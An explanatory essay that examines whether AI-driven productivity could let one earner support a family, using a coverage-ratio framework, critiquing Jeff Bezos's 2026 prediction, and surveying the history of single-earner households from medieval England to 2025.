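# Could Automation Let One Earner Support a Family?

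## What it means for one earner to support a family

A single-earner couple is two adults who live together, of whom one does paid work. Economists have long asked whether that one wage can support both adults and their children, and politicians still debate it. In the United States, people in both major parties want families to be able to live on one income. City Journal (2023) quotes both Robert Reich, a former Democratic labor secretary, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who wants an economy where people can "raise a family on a single income". In October 2026 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, predicted that AI would raise productivity so much that couples could live on one paycheck. Checking such a claim requires specifying which family it concerns, how many hours the earner works and what the family should be able to buy.

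### Households and the wages meant for them

Ruggles (2015), in *Patriarchy, Power, and Pay*, sorts American married couples since 1800 by how they made their living. In a corporate family, the husband is self-employed, usually on a farm, and the wife has no occupation outside the family business. In a male-breadwinner family, the husband works for a wage or salary and the census lists no occupation for the wife. A female-breadwinner family reverses those roles, and in a dual-earner family both partners do paid work, full-time or part-time. A wife in a corporate farm family in 1850 drew no wage, but as a rule neither did her husband. Since they worked the same farm, it would be odd to say that he supported her.

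A lone parent also lives on one wage, but needs a higher one than a couple with the same number of children and one partner at home. The MIT Living Wage Calculator (2026) estimates the cost of basic needs in every American county. In Hawaii County, which is expensive, a lone parent with two children must earn $64.03 an hour in a full-time job. One earner in a couple with two children needs only $52.74, although that wage has to support four people instead of three. The lone parent pays $22,062 a year for childcare that the couple's other partner provides unpaid, and also pays more tax. In Texas, which is cheaper, the Star-Telegram (2026) reports from the same calculator that a lone parent with three children needs $56.14 an hour and a one-income couple with the same number needs $43.35.

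A family wage is meant to support a worker, a spouse and children. A living wage is usually smaller. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, defines a living wage as enough for a decent standard of living for "workers and their families", but its *A methodology to estimate the needs of workers and their families* (2025) divides the family's costs by an assumed 1.5 full-time workers. If a family needs $60,000 a year, the living wage is $40,000, so a couple with one earner on that wage falls a third short. The manual chapter *Number of workers per family* (2017) says that "a living wage is a family wage", but it also calls it unrealistic in this century to expect a single male worker to support the family, and it divides the family's costs by a number between one and two workers.

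Other living wages cover only one person. *What constitutes a living wage?*, a guide from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a full-time worker in Los Angeles needs $26.81 an hour to live alone and $62.55 to support another adult and two children. An employer there could truthfully advertise a living wage while paying less than half of what a worker needs to support that family.

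### The coverage ratio

A single number can hold all of this. Call it the coverage ratio, C:

C = (hourly pay × hours × (1 − tax rate) + transfers) / cost of the basket

Hours are the hours of paid work in a year. The tax rate is the average share of pay that goes to income and payroll taxes, and transfers are public payments such as child benefit or tax credits. The basket lists the goods and services a family needs, with quantities. If C is 1 or more, one earner is enough. Economic historians use a similar measure, the welfare ratio, and poverty statistics follow the same logic. The Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026) explains that both official American measures compare a family's income with its need and count the family as poor if its income falls short.

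An earner who makes $30 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year has a gross income of $60,000. Taxes at 20% leave $48,000, and transfers of $4,000 bring the total to $52,000. If the basket costs $65,000, C is 0.8. For C to reach 1, hourly pay would have to rise by 27%, to about $38. Total resources need to rise by only 25%, but pay has to rise by more because transfers are fixed in this example. C would also reach 1 if the basket became a fifth cheaper. Automation might in principle raise pay or make the basket cheaper.

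### Fixed baskets and moving ones

Most disagreement about C is about its denominator. An absolute standard uses the same basket for every year compared, while a relative standard lets the basket change with what is normal at the time. The official American poverty threshold is absolute. UC Davis' *What are the poverty thresholds today?* explains that the government adjusts it each year only for consumer prices. The newer Supplemental Poverty Measure is relative. According to the Census Bureau working paper *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026), its threshold is now 82% of median expenditures, so it rises when ordinary families spend more.

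Britain has a relative basket written by members of the public. For the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026), researchers at Loughborough University convened 13 groups of seven to nine people and asked them to agree, item by item, on what a household needs to live with dignity. The 2026 groups concluded that families could no longer realistically expect social housing, and moving the model family into private renting raised the earnings that a couple with two children needs by about £3,800 a year. Groups also gave working-age adults without children a £5.99 streaming subscription; one woman in Norwich had felt left out because she had never seen *Stranger Things*. Neither decision would change a price index. As the Manhattan Institute argues in its proposal for a "Cost-of-Thriving Index", new social norms can make a good necessary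 without affecting inflation.

The choice of basket matters a great deal for any argument from productivity. Enough growth in pay will eventually raise C above 1 if the basket is fixed, but it may never do so if the basket is tied to median spending, because that basket grows along with everybody's income. If most couples have two earners, their spending largely determines how much a one-earner couple has to earn.

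Trust for London's *Poverty definitions and thresholds* (2026) lists thresholds in current use for a couple with two children. Suppose such a couple in Inner London has £600 a week left after paying for its housing:

| Standard | Threshold per week | C at £600 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Destitution: income too low for essentials such as food, heating and clothing | £243 | 2.5 |
| UK poverty line: 60% of median income after housing costs | £519 | 1.2 |
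| Minimum Income Standard, Inner London | £859 | 0.7 |

The thresholds come from slightly different years, but the gaps between them are too wide for that to matter. The same income is more than twice what the couple needs by one threshold, a little more than enough by another, and 30% too little by a third. A claim that one wage used to be enough, or soon will be, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which goods and services the wage has to cover.

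### Where hourly pay comes from

Hourly pay is the term in the ratio that a productivity boom should raise, and it breaks into three factors:

typical hourly pay = output per hour × labour share × (typical pay / average pay)

Output per hour is labour productivity. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, with the rest going to owners of capital and land. Multiplying these two gives average hourly pay. The last factor corrects for inequality, since a few very high salaries pull the average above what the worker in the middle earns. If output is $60 an hour, the labour share is two-thirds and typical pay is three-quarters of the average, the typical worker earns $30 an hour. The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why pay changes, but it shows where a productivity gain can be lost before it reaches the typical worker.

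Each factor can change without the others. Better machines raise output per hour even if everyone's share of it stays the same. The labour share falls if the owners of the machines keep a larger share of output. If a firm raises only its executives' pay, average pay rises but the middle worker's pay does not, even though labour as a whole may have lost nothing.

In the United States, changes in pay inequality and in labour's share of income have sometimes had opposite effects on the median worker's pay. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Contributions to gap between median hourly compensation and productivity growth, 1979-2019*, widening inequality slowed growth in the median worker's hourly compensation by 1.09 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2000, while a rising labour share added 0.53 points. From 2000 to 2007, inequality slowed that growth by 0.54 points a year, and a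 falling labour share slowed it by another 0.65.

If output per hour in the example doubles to $120 and the other factors hold, typical pay doubles to $60 and C rises from 0.8 to 1.54. If instead the labour share falls to a half and typical pay falls to two-thirds of the average, the typical worker gets $40 an hour. Pay has then risen 33% while output has risen 100%, and C is 1.05, just above the threshold.

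Prices can still undo that gain. Statisticians adjust output for the prices of everything the economy produces, including machinery and exports, but families buy a different mix, some of it imported. The prices of what workers buy have risen faster than the prices of what they produce, a gap the Economic Policy Institute (2012) calls the "terms of trade" wedge. If the family's basket became 10% more expensive relative to output, C in the example would drop from 1.05 back to 0.95. In *Productivity and Pay*, Stansbury and Summers (2017) therefore use consumer prices to study workers' living standards and producer prices to study how firms divide their income.

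They also caution that output should be net of depreciation, because money spent replacing worn-out equipment is nobody's income. Pay, they add, should include benefits such as employer health insurance, which have grown as a share of American compensation. But a premium paid by the employer does not help with the rent, so for the coverage ratio it is simplest to count the premium in both pay and the basket, or in neither.

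### Cases that strain the definition

If the earner on $30 an hour works 70 hours a week for 50 weeks, with the same tax rate and transfers, C is 1.35. It passes 1 at about 51 hours a week. Only one person is earning, but the Economic Policy Institute's budgets for a couple with one full-time and one half-time job assume 60 hours a week between them, 10 fewer than this earner works alone. The ILO's definition refers to normal hours of work, and the World Economic Forum (2024) specifies that this excludes overtime. C should have the same limit, because otherwise even a low wage could count as supporting a family if the earner worked enough hours.

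Whether one wage can support a family also depends on whether the family owns its home outright. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Research Supplemental Poverty Measure (in dollars), 2025* (2026) puts the threshold for two adults and two children at $41,701 if they rent and $34,326 if they own without a mortgage. An earner who brings home $36,000 therefore has a C of 0.86 as a tenant and 1.05 as an owner. The owner's figure describes that household fairly, but it is a poor guide to what the wage can support, because earlier wages, or somebody's parents, paid for the house. For a couple starting out, the basket has to include rent or a mortgage.

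Childcare is harder to account for, because the family's basket changes when the second partner takes a job. In Hawaii County, a couple with two children needs $109,706 before tax if one partner stays home and $140,767 if both work full-time. The second job must therefore bring in $31,061 to cover childcare and extra tax. A full-time job at the local minimum wage of $16 pays $33,280, which leaves the family about $2,200 ahead before the cost of a second commute, which the calculator doesn't include. MassINC, which budgets for a middle-class life in Massachusetts, finds a larger gap between one-earner and two-earner budgets, roughly $70,000 in the early childhood years, because its basket also requires more saving as income rises.

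Some published figures leave out this saving. The Economic Policy Institute's $62.55 for a sole earner in Los Angeles is twice the $31.27 it gives for each of two earners. According to its technical notes (Economic Policy Institute, 2026), its two-parent budgets assume that both parents have jobs and pay for childcare, so the one-earner figure includes the cost of care that the parent at home could provide. The MIT calculator handles children better but assigns no value to other work in the home. Its basket for a childless couple costs $67,168 after tax whether one partner has a job or both do, even though a partner at home could cook meals that the couple would otherwise buy.

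Some families reach 1 only through tax credits. If the transfers in the first example rose from $4,000 to $17,000, C would be exactly 1, although pay alone would cover 74% of the basket. The definition counts this family because it can live on one job. Measuring whether the *wage* supports the family requires a second figure that leaves out transfers. It would be strange to insist on a strict wage-only test, because the Economic Policy Institute estimates that working-age households in the middle fifth of American incomes get 10% of their income from social insurance and means-tested benefits.

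Transfers also shrink as pay rises, which the simple formula omits. Big Issue reported that in Britain in 2025, a couple with two children and one full-time job at the legal minimum wage reached 66% of the Minimum Income Standard, including benefits. With two such jobs, the couple reached 82%. The second job added only 16 percentage points because means-tested benefits shrink as earnings grow and a second job adds childcare costs. A raise for a single earner reduces benefits in the same way. In the tax-credit example, $10,000 more in take-home pay raises C by 0.15 if transfers stay fixed, but by half as much if the family loses 50 cents of benefits for each extra dollar.

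## The argument that automation will make one paycheck enough

In an interview with Bret Baier of Fox News at Blue Origin's factory on October 7, 2026, Jeff Bezos, who owns the rocket company, predicted that couples with two incomes would no longer need both. He said "one of the people might drop out" (Liverance, 2026, *Jeff Bezos Says Families Won't Need Two Paychecks in the AI Era*). He expected other people to work less, and imagined a worker deciding, "I can support my family working three days a week" (Fore, 2026, *Jeff Bezos says a 3-day workweek and more single-income households*). Employers would then struggle to hire, he said. Bezos gave no date for these changes and, as Mullick (2026) points out in *Jeff Bezos says AI could enable three-day workweeks*, he did not explain how higher productivity would raise household incomes.

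He had made the case more fully in May, in an interview whose transcript CNBC (2026) published. There he also forecast that food and housing construction would get cheaper, provided that regulators did not hamper AI too early. He wanted software to approve or reject building permits in ten seconds. He also wanted the lower-earning half of Americans to pay no tax, and gave the example of a nurse in Queens who earns $75,000 and pays more than $12,000 in tax. Each of these changes would raise the coverage ratio, but the tax cut doesn't depend on AI and would raise the nurse's take-home pay by about 19%.

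In June, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, Bezos again predicted a labour shortage but gave a different reason. "We have an endless set of things to invent," he said, according to Fox Business' *Jeff Bezos predicts AI will create a labor shortage*. Most ideas for new products go nowhere because they are too hard to build. If AI makes them feasible, employers will want more workers. On CNBC and Fox News, he had said the shortage would come from workers leaving. But if people leave a job because they can afford to, they must already be better off, so their leaving can't be the cause. Rising demand for workers could explain higher pay, but it would also raise the second partner's pay, so the family would lose more income if that partner stopped working.

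### Bezos's stake, and others who expect less work

Bezos co-founded and helps run Prometheus, a startup that makes AI tools for designing physical objects such as jet engines. *'AI is going to create a labor shortage'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that it has raised $12 billion at a valuation of about $41 billion. The Independent's *Jeff Bezos rejects fear that AI will take humans' jobs* (2026) lists BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Bezos himself among the investors, and reports talks about a $100 billion fund to buy manufacturers and use AI in their operations. *Jeff Bezos reveals his vision for America's next frontier* (Price, 2026) reports that Blue Origin plans data centres in orbit. Amazon expects to spend more than $200 billion on capital projects this year, mostly on data centres. Bezos would therefore gain if the public and regulators were relaxed about AI, which is a good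 reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

Amazon has also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, the largest reduction in its history according to the Miami Herald. Reuters reported another, smaller round the day after the Fox interview aired. Bezos told Baier that the earlier cuts followed over-expansion during the pandemic, and in May he said they were "Not because of AI." But Gioino lists Amazon among the companies that have cited AI as a driver of cuts, and outsiders can't easily reconcile the two accounts. A company can also cut staff to help pay for data centres before AI does anybody's work, so the cuts are weak evidence either that AI is replacing workers or that it isn't.

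Other business leaders expect shorter hours. Fortune (2025) reported that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had predicted a two-day working week and said that "the purpose of life is not just to do jobs". Fore also lists Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase and Elon Musk among the leaders who think AI will shorten the week, and describes disagreement over how far this will go and whether work could become optional. Gates is less optimistic about the transition. In an August 2026 essay, he expected "one of the most turbulent times in human history", according to Murray-Sterzel (2026) in *Jeff Bezos predicts AI could let families live on one paycheck*.

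### Five premises

For Bezos's prediction to come true, five things have to happen:

1. Output per hour rises much faster than before. If it doesn't, one paycheck may still become enough eventually, but AI will not have brought the date forward.
2. Typical pay rises with output per hour. If it doesn't, the gain goes to shareholders or to the best-paid employees, and a couple on ordinary wages still needs both jobs.
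3. The remaining earner still has a job. If not, the family has no paycheck at all, however much an hour of work would have paid.
4. The family's costs rise more slowly than pay. If they don't, the earner gets a bigger paycheck that covers no more of the basket than before.
5. Couples take the gain as fewer earners. If they don't, they could live on one paycheck but go on earning two.

Bezos's claim that a second income will be optional depends only on the premises about what a family can afford, which cover output, pay, jobs and costs. In the version he gave Fox News, the labour shortage also depends on couples choosing to give up the second income.

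Slow productivity growth is the least damaging failure, because pay can still reach the same level by growing at an ordinary rate for a long time. It is worse if pay lags behind productivity, because even a boom may then do little for the family. In the previous section's example, typical pay rose by only a third while output per hour doubled. Murray-Sterzel notes that if companies keep the savings as profit or cut staff, families may lose a second income without getting the promised free time. A government could tax those profits and send the money to families, which would raise the transfers in the coverage ratio. When asked about a universal basic income, Bezos said he would rather stop taxing the nurse.

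A tax cut does nothing for somebody without earnings. If the earner in the previous section's example lost the job and received only the $4,000 in transfers, C would fall from 0.8 to 0.06. Bezos argues that employment will grow. He told The Wall Street Journal in June, as The Independent reports, that AI would cut the number of people needed for a task by a factor of ten but create "more than 10x" as many opportunities. Total employment is the number of projects multiplied by the people on each. If teams shrink to a tenth of their size, employment rises by 20% when the number of projects grows twelvefold, but halves when it grows only fivefold. Bezos offered no evidence for his figure, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast heavy losses of entry-level office jobs. Even if Bezos is right about total employment, a particular family's earner could lose a job and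 not find a new one at the same pay.

Lower prices can partly substitute for higher pay. Suppose two partners earn 60 and 40 and spend all 100. The first partner's 60 would cover their spending if everything they buy became 40% cheaper. One paycheck would also be enough if pay rose by 25% and prices fell by 25%, since the first partner's pay and the couple's spending would both be 75. But the price of a house includes more than construction. Bezos himself blames high rents on zoning and slow permits, and faster permitting would help only where the law allows the building.

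### How long it would take

Bezos gave no timeline, but it's easy to calculate one for a given rate of growth. Let f be the first partner's pay, and let s be what the second partner's job adds to the family budget after the costs of having it. To replace the second job, the first partner's pay has to rise by s/f. If real pay grows at a rate g each year, this takes

years = ln(1 + s/f) / ln(1 + g)

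where ln is the natural logarithm. For partners who earn 60 and 40, s/f is 40/60, a rise of 67%. A worker who wants to go from five days a week to three without losing income needs the same rise, because 5/3 is also 1.67.

The table gives the wait for several cases, keeping the family's spending at today's level:

| Change | Rise in pay needed | Years at 1% growth | At 2% | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
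| Partner earning 60 replaces one earning 40, or five days become three | 67% | 51 | 26 | 17 | 10 |
| Same couple, but the second job costs 10 in childcare, travel and tax | 50% | 41 | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Partners earn the same, and one stops | 100% | 70 | 35 | 23 | 14 |
| Partner earning 40 replaces one earning 60, or five days become two | 150% | 92 | 46 | 31 | 19 |
| Partner earning 60 becomes the only earner and works three days | 178% | 103 | 52 | 35 | 21 |

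American output per hour has grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run. If pay keeps up with that, the couple earning 60 and 40 can drop the second job in 26 years with no help from AI. If they are 30 now, that may be too late to help them much, because they will be 56 and their children will probably have left home. If pay grew by 5% a year instead, they could drop the job at 40, about 16 years sooner. For AI to make that possible, it would have to keep real pay growing at more than twice the usual rate for a decade. Even at that pace, a couple that wants one earner working a three-day week would wait 21 years.

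Because a second job has costs, one paycheck becomes enough sooner. In the table's second row, the couple gives up 40 in pay but saves 10 in costs, so the first partner has to earn only 30 more. Some families would need much less. The couple in Hawaii County, whose second job paid minimum wage and left them about $2,200 a year ahead, would need only a small raise to do without it.

However, take-home pay can understate what a job contributes. Liverance gives the example of a 58-year-old human resources director who earns $90,000 and is married to a consultant earning $160,000. She pays $12,650 in income tax and $6,885 in payroll tax on her wages and puts $32,500 into her retirement account, which leaves $37,965 to spend. That is s if the couple counts only spending money, but s rises to $70,465 if they also count her retirement saving. If she stopped working now instead of at 67, she would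 also lose employer contributions, health insurance and some of her Social Security pension. Liverance puts the total cost to her retirement at about $630,000. Her age makes the case unusual, but younger workers also get pensions and insurance through their jobs.

Small departures from the premises can together add decades to the wait. If output per hour grows by 3% a year but typical pay grows only half as fast, the first couple in the table waits 34 years instead of 17. If the cost of their basket also rises one percentage point faster than prices in general, their pay grows only about half a percent a year faster than that cost, and the wait becomes about a century. Tax policy could shorten the wait. For a sole earner taxed like the nurse in Queens, abolishing the tax would cut the further rise needed from 67% to 40%. At 2% growth, that shortens the wait from 26 years to 17, roughly what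 an extra percentage point of growth would do.

All these figures assume that the couple is content with what it spends today. But couples who keep both jobs get the same percentage raises. After 26 years of 2% annual raises, such a couple earns 167, while the couple that gave up a job earns 100. The one-earner couple has 60% of the other's income, the same share the first partner earned at the start. It can afford what it spent 26 years ago, but compared with two-earner couples it is no better off than if it had given up the job then.

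### Productivity has already risen fourfold

American output per hour has grown 2% a year since 1950 and is now more than four times as high. If pay had kept pace, a worker could now earn in about ten hours what a 40-hour week paid in 1950, adjusted for inflation. By the arithmetic above, that would be enough to replace a second income several times over. Yet the share of American different-sex couples with children under 18 in which both parents work full-time rose from 31% in 1975 to 52% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center figures that Murray-Sterzel cites. The other couples are not all single-earner couples, since many have one partner in part-time work, but the trend is the opposite of the one Bezos predicts.

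When his CNBC interviewer asked whether this time was different, he replied, "No, it's not different, it's even better", and compared AI to the plow and the steam engine. That comparison makes it hard for him to dismiss this history as irrelevant. If AI enriches people as earlier inventions did, the decades since 1950 are the obvious place to see what families do with the gains.

Defenders of the prediction can reply that couples chose to consume more. A family willing to live as people did in 1950, in a small house with one car and the medicine of the time, might manage on one wage today. On this account, productivity did make a second income optional by the standards of 1950, but most couples wanted larger homes, more education for their children and medical treatments that nobody could buy then, and they took second jobs to pay for them. Bezos allows for this choice, saying of the two-earner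 household, "If you want it, fine."

The reply is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with a labour shortage. If couples spent a fourfold gain on a higher standard of living, we should expect them to spend the next gain the same way. Other explanations could also account for this history. Much of the growth may never have reached typical pay, or it may have gone to housing and childcare, or many women may have wanted careers and money of their own whatever their husbands earned. Each explanation would cast doubt on a different premise.

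Bezos could answer that people's wants are limited, so once they are comfortable enough, they will value a free day more than another purchase. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes relied on a similar idea to forecast a 15-hour work week. But that answer is hard to reconcile with what Bezos told VivaTech. If there is always more to invent, and customers want to buy it, couples will keep finding uses for a second paycheck.

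## How many families have lived on one wage, from medieval England to 2025

The number of families with one earner doesn't show how well those families lived. A family may have one earner because that person's pay covers everything it needs, or because nobody else in it can find work. Since 1950, American couples have grown richer while single-earner couples have become rarer. People who want one paycheck to be enough often describe it as a return to the traditional family, and critics sometimes reply that this family is a myth. Both sides tend to confuse how common single-earner families were with how well they lived.

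### England before 1850

Many English families already depended on wages in the Middle Ages, so whether one wage could support a family mattered even then. Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf (2022) report in *Beyond the male breadwinner* that around 1290 about 40% of households had no land or less than three acres, and about a third of people lived from wage labour. In 1299, a man with three acres on one Worcestershire manor had to work for others 130 days a year to keep a family of five at bare subsistence. Workers' families made up 56% of English families in 1688 and 66% in 1867.

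No census shows who earned what in medieval families, so economic historians usually ask whether a man's pay would have been enough to support a family. They multiply a labourer's daily wage by 250 working days and compare the total with the cost of a basket of goods for a family. Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf (2021) acknowledge, in a blog post with the same title as their article, that by this method a labourer could support a wife and three children at a "respectable" standard from the Black Death in the fourteenth century to the industrial revolution.

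Nobody knows whether casual labourers found 250 days of work a year. Horrell and colleagues instead use what men earned under annual contracts, drawing on more than 6,000 payments, mainly to unskilled rural workers. They assume that casual labourers earned about the same over a year, since otherwise workers or employers would have switched to the better deal. For the period after the Black Death, their estimate of men's income is lower than the older method's, and too low for one man's pay to cover the family's basket. After about 1700, their estimate is higher than the older one.

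Next they work out how much the rest of the family had to add. Their standard couple marries at 25 and has three children, five years apart. The husband works full-time until he is 65. His wife works for wages one day a week until she is 45, then two days a week until she is 65. The evidence on how often wives worked for wages is limited but consistent with these assumptions. Married women at Chalvington worked 53 days in 1441, and two women on a farm near Sheffield some centuries later worked 112 and 124 days a year.

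The basket contains food, clothing, heating and housing. An adult needs one basket and a child half of one, so the family at its largest needs 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 baskets. A "bare-bones" basket costs about half as much, but the three historians think that nobody could do heavy farm work on it for long. Couples may save in one stage of life and spend in the next, and they start with savings from ten years of full-time work before marriage. If the money still runs short, the children have to make up the difference:

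days of work per child = (cost of baskets − parents' pay − savings) / (child's daily wage × number of working-age children)

If a family was 600 pence short in a year and had two children who could each earn 3 pence a day, both had to work 100 days.

By this calculation, the standard family needed its children's pay before about 1400 and again from about 1560 to 1670. In the worst decades, every child of working age had to work more than 300 days a year. From about 1400 to 1550, and after about 1700, the parents' pay and savings were enough. The amount a young couple could save before marriage rose from about a third of a basket a year before the Black Death to almost five baskets a year by 1850.

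Even in the good periods, this family did not live on one wage, because the calculations include the wife's 50 to 100 days of paid work and any savings from before she married. The calculations also show what a family needed, which may differ from what it did. For example, children may have worked even in a prosperous decade, or looked for work in a bad one and found none.

Many families were also larger than the standard one. For the years after 1560, Horrell and colleagues use parish registers to follow real marriages. Hannah and John North, who married in Hampshire in 1804, had seven children, one of whom died as a baby. The family needed 2 baskets at first, 3.8 after ten years and 5.4 at the peak, about 50% more than the standard family. In the largest families of the early nineteenth century, every able-bodied child had to work up to 60 days a year even if both parents were healthy and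 earning.

About a third of working families lacked a father who earned a normal wage, because he had died, left or fallen ill, or could not find steady work. In many of these families, the mother was the only adult earner. If her husband was at home and earned nothing, her full-time pay could not buy a respectable living, except for childless couples near the end of the period. A widow with children was slightly better off because she did not have a husband to feed. The historians estimate that families without a husband's pay needed about £2.4 million in poor relief in 1801. Total spending that year was about £4 million, some of which went to orphans and the unemployed, so the estimate is at least plausible.

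### Who earned the money in industrial Britain

Household budgets provide direct evidence from the late eighteenth century onward. For *The Origins and Expansion of the Male Breadwinner Family*, Horrell and Humphries collected budgets from 59 sources for the years 1787 to 1865, including 1,350 households with both a husband and a wife. They analyzed each occupation separately and weighted the results by the number of men in it, because the surviving budgets are not a representative sample.

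In many occupations, men already brought in most of the family's money before industrialisation. By the middle of the nineteenth century, their share averaged about four-fifths. At the end of the eighteenth century, wives contributed only 3% to 10% of family income, and in general children earned more in total than their mothers did. Yet a large share of wives did some paid work:

| Husband's work | Wives with paid work, 1787–1815 | 1821–1840 | 1846–1865 |
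|---|---|---|---|
| Farm labour, low-wage counties | 85% | 85% | 63% |
| Farm labour, high-wage counties | 55% | 22% | 48% |
| Mining and metalwork | 40% | 33% | 0% |
| Textile factories | 37% | 86% | 100% |
| Outwork, such as weaving at home | 46% | 54% | 69% |
| Skilled trades | 63% | 63% | 43% |
| All, weighted by occupation | 66% | 62% | 45% |

The rows for mining, factories and trades each cover fewer than 100 families across all years, so the exact 0% and 100% figures are weak evidence. The farm families are a better guide. In low-wage counties, most labourers' wives did paid work, but it was seasonal and never brought in more than about 12% of family income. Few of these families had one earner if that means nobody else earned anything, but most did if it means one person's wage paid for most of what the family bought.

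The reasons families came to depend on a man's wage differed by occupation. Miners' pay rose faster than their families grew, so their wives and children had less need to earn. They also had fewer chances to earn after Parliament restricted the employment of women and children underground in 1842. Farm labourers were among the worst-paid men in the country, so their wives had strong reason to work, but jobs for women in the countryside were disappearing. Among home weavers and other outworkers, more wives took paid work over the period, but the wives' share of family income fell by half after reaching 11% in the 1840s.

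Higher pay did not always produce single-earner couples. Men in factory families earned relatively good wages, but their wives and children kept working because the same mills offered them jobs. Horrell and Humphries also used data on 930 households to test how wages affected whether wives worked. A wife was less likely to work if her husband earned more and more likely to work if she could earn more herself, as economists would predict. But wives' employment fell faster in the first half of the century than these variables can explain. Horrell and Humphries attribute the rest of the fall to laws, trade-union rules and new ideas about respectable wives. They may be right, but their regression measures the rest as a time trend, which also includes the effect of anything else that changed, such as jobs that vanished without affecting recorded wages.

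A family could also move between types over time. In 296 budgets from Lancashire and Cheshire in 1816 and 1817, men's earnings levelled off early and fell from about the age of 45, while their families' needs kept growing. Children made up the difference, bringing in about a third of family income when their parents were in middle age. Contrary to what a modern economist would expect, wives with a baby under two were more likely to work than other wives. Wives tended to stop working once a child was old enough to take over. A family might therefore have two earners when the parents were 25 and several when they were 45, without the father ever being the only earner.

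### American couples since 1800

In the United States, few husbands earned wages at the start of the nineteenth century. About three-quarters of the workforce was in agriculture in 1800, and corporate families, who worked together on their own farm or in their own business, remained the majority throughout the century. Ruggles finds that in 1850 about two-thirds of men were self-employed, unpaid sons in a family enterprise, or slaves. Another 15% were unskilled workers, mostly farmhands who got much of their pay as room and board and usually could not afford to marry, and a young man's best chance of marrying was to inherit a farm.

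That changed as wage work spread. Factory jobs grew by 600% between 1850 and 1900, and offices and shops hired more men too. By 1920, male-breadwinner families outnumbered corporate ones. They made up a majority of married couples from about 1920 to 1960, peaking at 57% in 1940. Dual-earner couples then replaced them as the most common type. By 2015, wives were the only earners in about a tenth of marriages.

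The peak in 1940 is surprising because people usually associate the one-income family with the 1950s. In 1940, the country was just coming out of the Great Depression, and men's wages were much lower than they later became. After the war, young men's pay rose quickly, but the share of male-breadwinner families was already falling. Employers were so short of workers that they dropped their rules against hiring married women, and many wives took the jobs.

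Opinion changed later than behaviour. In 1970, 44% of wives under 45 were in the labour force, but fewer than 20% of wives disagreed that the man should be the achiever and the woman should take care of the home. Even among wives with jobs, 70% agreed. Someone who grew up in the 1960s could easily remember the male-breadwinner family as normal, because most people still described it that way after a large share of wives had gone to work.

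### Goldin's curve and the work that censuses missed

The economic historian Claudia Goldin described the long-run pattern of women's employment as a U. In a farming economy, most women work alongside their husbands or fathers, usually without pay. As production moves to factories, fewer women work, because men's pay rises enough for families to afford to have the wife at home, and because the jobs open to wives are mostly hard manual work that carries a stigma. Later, women's employment rises again as they get more education and can find cleaner, better-paid work in offices and schools. Ruggles places the bottom of the American U at the time when male-breadwinner families were most common.

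The left side of the U in women's employment exists only if farm wives count as workers. Ruggles counts them because a farm could not run without their labour. If only women who earned wages are counted, the U almost disappears, and women's employment rises from a very low level. In 1850, factories offered the best jobs available to women but employed only 1.3% of them. Both counts are legitimate, but they lead to different conclusions about what was traditional.

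Wives in towns are harder to classify, because Ruggles has to rely on the occupations listed in the census. A woman who took in lodgers, sewed at home for a few hours a day or helped with the harvest could easily have no occupation listed. The British budgets include income that a single question about occupation can miss. In the sample from Lancashire and Cheshire, outworkers' families had 24 of the 26 lodgers. Farm families also kept pigs, grew potatoes and gathered leftover grain after the harvest, and women and children did most of this work. Among the farm families that did this in the 1840s, Horrell and Humphries value the produce at nearly a third of the man's earnings, usually more than his wife's wages.

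The American figure of 57% therefore probably overstates the share of families in which only one person earned money. It is a better estimate of the share that relied mainly on one wage, because most of the uncounted work paid little. Leaving out this work also makes the later rise of dual-earner couples look steeper than it was. When a wife gave up paid sewing at home for an office job, the census began counting her as a worker, but the family may have had two earners all along.

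### Couples with children in 2025

For recent decades, surveys ask directly about each partner's work. Minkin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *For Working Parents, the Boundary Between Work and Family Is Often Blurred*, a report from the Pew Research Center, use American census surveys to classify couples with children under 18:

| Work arrangement | 1975 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents full-time | 31% | 52% |
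| Father full-time, mother part-time | 18% | 15% |
| Father full-time, mother not employed | 42% | 23% |
| Other | 9% | 10% |

These figures do not continue Ruggles's series, which includes couples without children. The 1975 figures cover only married couples, while the 2025 figures include unmarried couples who live together. Neither difference could explain a change this large. In 1975 the father was already the only earner in fewer than half of these couples. The main change since then is that more mothers work full-time and fewer have no job. Part-time work has become slightly less common among mothers.

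The arrangement still exists, and it is most common among mothers with less education. Among couples in which the mother has some college education or less, 30% have a father who works full-time and a mother who is not employed, up from 25% in 2000. The share is 21% if she has a bachelor's degree and 11% if she has a postgraduate degree. One explanation is that a mother who can earn only a low wage gains little from a job after paying for childcare, as in the Hawaii County example. But more women now finish college than in 2000, so mothers who did not may differ more from the average than they did then. The share also varies by ethnicity, from 17% of Black mothers with partners to 32% of Hispanic mothers with partners.

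Many of these families do not feel that one wage is enough. Minkin and colleagues asked working parents how their arrangement had affected the family's finances. Among fathers who worked full-time and had a partner without a job, 19% said the effect was positive and 41% said it was negative. When both parents worked full-time, 83% said it was positive. But 85% of the sole-earning fathers thought their arrangement was good for their children, compared with 49% of parents in couples with two full-time jobs. The survey included only parents with jobs, so it left out the mothers at home.

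Other rich countries have also moved away from the male-breadwinner family, but they have not all ended up with two full-time jobs. In the Netherlands, the most common pattern among parents is that the father works full-time and the mother part-time, which the Dutch call one-and-a-half earners. In Japan, couples in which only the husband had a job outnumbered dual-earner couples until the 1990s. Dual-earner couples are now more than twice as common, but many of the wives work part-time. A statistic that counts any paid job as a second income makes the Netherlands look much like the United States, although a Dutch family usually loses far less pay if the mother stops working.

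### Is the one-wage family traditional, or a myth?

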